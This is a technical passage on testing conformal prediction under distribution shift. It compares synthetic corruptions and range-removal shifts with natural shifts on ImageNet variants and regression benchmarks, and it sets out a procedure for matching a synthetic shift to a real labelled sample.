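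Kasa and Taylor's published results can be used to test this idea. They give accuracy and coverage for two ResNets and four vision transformers (DeiT and ViT) under four corruptions (contrast, brightness, Gaussian noise and motion blur), averaged over five severities. A straight line fitted to a network's four points predicts its coverage at any given accuracy. The table compares the coverage predicted at each network's ImageNet-V2 accuracy with the measured coverage. The predictions are a new calculation and do not appear in their paper.

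The threshold rule is the fixed probability cutoff used in several earlier tests. Adaptive prediction sets (APS) resemble the sets of Kompa and colleagues, but they use calibration to set the total probability that the labels must reach.

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-V2 | Threshold rule, predicted → measured | APS, predicted → measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63.2% | 80.8% → 80.9% | 90.2% → 86.3% |
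| ResNet-152 | 67.0% | 82.4% → 81.5% | 90.2% → 86.1% |
| DeiT-S | 70.7% | 81.0% → 81.1% | 92.5% → 90.1% |
| DeiT-B | 73.3% | 79.4% → 81.3% | 93.9% → 87.7% |
| ViT-S | 70.3% | 81.3% → 80.7% | 89.2% → 87.2% |
| ViT-B | 74.0% | 79.7% → 80.5% | 90.2% → 87.7% |

The predictions for the threshold rule are all within two points of the measured value, while those for APS are all two to six points too high.

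Set size probably explains the difference. The threshold rule returned only one to three labels on average, so its coverage can't be far above accuracy. APS returns more labels when a network spreads its probability widely, and corruptions seem to cause this more than new photographs do. With ResNet-50, the average APS set had 28 labels under brightness changes and 16 on ImageNet-V2, although accuracy was almost the same (65% and 63%). With DeiT-B, the average set had 216 labels under contrast changes and 18 on ImageNet-V2, although accuracy was 73% in both cases.

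A corruption test can therefore overstate the performance of methods that rely on the network detecting that something is wrong. The entropy correction described earlier is one such method, and it did much better on severe contrast corruption than on natural shifts.

Predictions for ImageNet-R were worse and were too high for all six networks, by 1 to 7 points for the threshold rule and 8 to 14 for APS. This comparison is less reliable because ImageNet-R has only 200 classes and the transformers' accuracy on it was below the range of the four corruption averages.

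### Which methods and networks keep their order

APS had higher coverage than the threshold rule for all six networks, under all four corruptions and on all three natural test sets (ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A). In *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?*, Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024) tested 17 newer networks, pretrained on large collections of images, on shifted versions of ImageNet. They also found that APS kept its coverage best, but it returned larger sets.

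So the synthetic tests ranked these two rules correctly. But we would expect the rule with larger sets to have higher coverage under almost any shift. A harder test would compare rules with the same average set size on clean data.

The ranking of networks under synthetic shift carried over less well to ImageNet-V2. With the threshold rule, motion blur reduced coverage to 53% for ResNet-50 and 72% for ViT-B, the lowest and highest of the six networks. On ImageNet-V2, all six had coverage between 80.5% and 81.5%, and ViT-B had the lowest. Calibration sets a separate threshold for each network so that its label sets omit the correct label for 10% of clean photographs. A better network therefore gets smaller sets, but not necessarily higher coverage after a shift. On ImageNet-V2, ViT-B returned 1.2 labels on average and ResNet-50 returned 2.5.

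Fillioux and colleagues found that transformers generally lost less coverage than convolutional networks under shift. Kasa and Taylor's results for APS on ImageNet-V2 agree, with coverage of about 86% for the two ResNets and between 87% and 90% for the transformers. The conformal rule can therefore affect whether the order of networks carries over.

### Regression with both kinds of shift

Gustafsson and colleagues provide the best evidence for regression, because they measure coverage under both synthetic and natural shifts. Their models predict one number from an image, such as the number of cells in it. They compare five methods:

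- Conformal intervals of fixed width around the prediction of one network.
- An ensemble of five networks, with intervals based on their disagreement.
- A Gaussian network, which predicts both a mean and a variance.
- An ensemble of five Gaussian networks.
- Quantile regression.

Each method's intervals were widened or narrowed until coverage was exactly 90% on validation images, so that every method started from the same point. On test images from the same distribution, coverage was between 90% and 91% for all five methods.

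The synthetic shifts removed part of the range of target values from the training and validation images. In one case, these images each contained 51 to 150 cells, while test images contained 1 to 200. The table gives coverage in percent, averaged over five trained networks or ensembles.

| Shift | Fixed width | Ensemble | Gaussian | Gaussian ensemble | Quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells, extremes removed | 55 | 50 | 54 | 59 | 52 |
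| Cells, middle removed | 64 | 68 | 66 | 71 | 64 |
| Chair angles, extremes removed | 62 | 61 | 62 | 62 | 66 |
| Chair angles, middle removed | 66 | 75 | 69 | 73 | 70 |
| Wealth from satellite images, other African countries | 87 | 87 | 84 | 87 | 82 |
| Skin lesions, Austria to Australia | 71 | 74 | 80 | 82 | 72 |
| Cell nuclei, other hospitals | 84 | 81 | 59 | 55 | 68 |
| Buildings, American cities to rural Austria | 64 | 77 | 70 | 81 | 76 |
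| Heart volume, contracted to relaxed | 60 | 71 | 73 | 80 | 71 |
| Brain tumours, random split | 89 | 88 | 87 | 87 | 88 |

Gustafsson and colleagues call the last six datasets "real-world", which is true of the images but not of every shift. They made a synthetic shift in the heart images by training on contracted hearts and testing on relaxed ones, which hold more blood. They split the brain scans at random, so there should be little or no shift. The small shortfall on the brain scans could be due to chance, because the thousands of test images are slices of only about 90 scans. This leaves four natural shifts: wealth, skin lesions, nuclei and buildings.

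The size of the synthetic coverage gap depends largely on how much of the range the tester removes from the training data. If the cell counts are spread evenly, half of the test images have between 51 and 150 cells. Coverage of 90% on these and zero on the others would average 45%, not far below the measured 50% to 59%. For chair angles, removing the extremes leaves two thirds of the range, so the same calculation gives 60%, and the measured values were 61% to 66%. Gustafsson and colleagues could have made the gap as small as they liked by removing less. In separate tests, they widened the range of test answers in steps, and coverage fell with each step.

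Averaged over the four synthetic shifts, the Gaussian ensemble had the highest coverage (66%) and the fixed-width intervals had the lowest (62%). The order was almost the same averaged over three of the natural shifts (wealth, skin lesions and buildings), with a rank correlation of 0.9, so a tester who relied on the synthetic order would have chosen well for those three. On nuclei, the best and worst methods changed places, so the same tester would have chosen the worst one. The fixed-width intervals covered 84% and the Gaussian ensemble 55%, while the other three methods kept their ranks. Including nuclei in the natural average lowers the rank correlation to 0.2.

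On the nuclei validation images, the Gaussian ensemble's intervals were on average 12% wider than the fixed-width ones, and its predictions were more accurate. Its coverage may have been low because its networks predicted too little variance on tissue that another hospital had prepared and stained differently. Fixed-width intervals can't shrink in this way. Gustafsson and colleagues say the cause is unclear.

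They also compared lost coverage with the rise in mean absolute error between validation and test images. Coverage was generally worse where error had risen more, which supports using error to match shifts, although nuclei were again an exception.

### Similar representations are weak evidence

Comparing how far synthetic and real data move a network's representations requires no labels, but it can mislead a tester. Guillory and colleagues measured this movement with the Fréchet distance, computed from the layer before the network's output. The distance predicted lost accuracy well for corruptions but poorly for natural shifts. The direction of a movement can matter far more than its size, as in the earlier example with 512 coordinates.

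In another use of representations, Gustafsson and colleagues fitted a mixture of four normal distributions to the training images' representations and had the Gaussian network abstain on images that were unlikely under this mixture. They set the cutoff so that the network abstained on 5% of validation images.

| Shift | Coverage, all images | Coverage, accepted images | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
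| Cells, extremes removed | 54% | 89% | 54% |
| Chair angles, extremes removed | 62% | 90% | 66% |
| Heart volume | 73% | 75% | 71% |
| Skin lesions | 80% | 82% | 85% |
| Cell nuclei | 59% | 60% | 91% |
| Buildings | 70% | 77% | 65% |

Abstaining restored coverage almost completely on the cells and chairs, including in the tests with the middle removed, but it helped much less on the natural shifts. A tester who used only cells and chairs would have wrongly concluded that abstaining solved the problem.

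The cell and chair tests were easy for this method because each mixed familiar images with images outside the training range, and the method only had to separate the two. In the cell test, about half the images were familiar, and the network accepted 54%. If a new hospital stains all its slides differently from the training slides, there may be no familiar images to accept.

The cells and chairs are also computer-generated images, which may be easier to separate than photographs or scans. The heart images provide some evidence for this. They are real, and Gustafsson and colleagues shifted their range of answers on purpose too, but the network abstained on 29% of them and gained only two points of coverage. So some of the difference between the two halves of the benchmark may come from the images rather than the way the shifts were made.

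### When the input means something different

Corrupting an image while keeping its label can't imitate a change in the relation between inputs and labels. In the satellite test, for example, a metal roof might be a sign of wealth in one country but common in poor villages in another. Blurring the photographs would not reproduce that difference, even if it lowered accuracy by the same amount.

A labelled sample from the new population can help detect such a change. Suppose the hospital records 400 stays after the clinic closes, half of them by patients aged 65 and over. Coverage is 90% for the younger patients and 58% for the older ones, so it averages 74%. The synthetic test assumed that coverage within the two age groups would stay at 95% and 70%, giving 82.5%. The fall from 90% to 74% then has two parts:

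- The new age mix accounts for 7.5 points, from 90% to 82.5%.
- Lower coverage within the age groups accounts for the other 8.5 points, from 82.5% to 74%.

With 200 patients in each group, the standard errors are about 3.5 points for the older patients and 2 points for the younger ones, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop within the groups. A change in the relation between input and answer could explain it, but so could a further change in the inputs, for example if the older patients are 85 on average instead of 70. The staff can check this by using narrower age groups, which requires more labelled cases.

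Which side of the interval the misses fall on also helps identify the cause. If nearly all the misses are stays that ended before the interval's lower bound, a new discharge policy is a more likely cause than sicker patients.

If the data were images or had dozens of columns, the staff could use the optimal-transport pairing described at the beginning, but the result would depend on how they measured similarity.

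### Matching a synthetic shift to a real sample

A few hundred labelled cases from the new population are enough for a useful check:

1. Draw the cases at random from the new population and label them by the same rules as the old ones. If the staff label only the clearest scans, the shift will look too mild.
2. Run each method on these cases with its original threshold, and record accuracy, coverage and width.
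3. For each synthetic shift, find the severity at which accuracy equals the accuracy on the real cases. For regression, match the mean absolute error.
4. Compare coverage and width at that severity with the real values.
5. Compare the order of methods under the matched shift with their order on the real cases.
6. Repeat the check with a second real sample, without choosing a different synthetic shift.

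Interpolating between severities is usually precise enough for step 3. With several models, the tester should again match severity on one reference model.

Suppose a classifier calibrated at one hospital gives these results on 400 scans from another. The numbers are invented.

| Data | Accuracy | Coverage | Mean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original hospital | 85% | 90% | 1.4 |
| New hospital | 72% | 81% | 1.8 |
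| Blur, matched | 72% | 82% | 1.9 |
| Noise, matched | 72% | 88% | 3.1 |
| Contrast, matched | 72% | 75% | 1.2 |

All three synthetic shifts match the real scans in accuracy, but only blur also comes close in coverage and width. Noise would make the method look safer than it is, because it makes the classifier return more labels than the real scans do. Contrast would make the method look worse than it is.

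The tester can judge these differences by subtracting accuracy from coverage. If the prediction set always includes the classifier's best guess, the result is the share of scans where the set contains the true label although the best guess is wrong. For the new hospital this is 9%, with a standard error of 1.4 points. It is 10% for blur, 16% for noise and 3% for contrast. Chance could easily explain the difference for blur, but not for the other two. (This ignores the error in the synthetic results, which is small if the tester has thousands of old scans.)

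The same 400 scans can test whether two methods rank in the same order under real change as under the synthetic shift. If only method A covers 5% of the scans and only method B covers another 2%, A leads by three points, with a standard error of 1.3 points. A lead of one point would be too small to confirm or refute the synthetic order. As before, the tester should first match the methods' widths on clean data.

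Step 6 matters because a tester who tries 15 corruptions will probably find one that fits a small sample by luck. Suppose accuracy is 66% on scans from a third hospital, and blur that lowers accuracy to the same level gives 77% coverage. If coverage on the third hospital's scans is also close to 77%, the tester has much better grounds for using blur. If it is 65%, the match at the second hospital was either luck or specific to that hospital.

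Once a synthetic shift has passed this check, the tester can apply it to all the old labelled scans. This helps when 400 new scans are too few, such as when testing whether coverage fails for a rare disease that appears in only five of them. Such results depend on blur affecting scans of the disease in the same way as the new hospital's equipment does, so the staff should check them against new cases of the disease as they come in.
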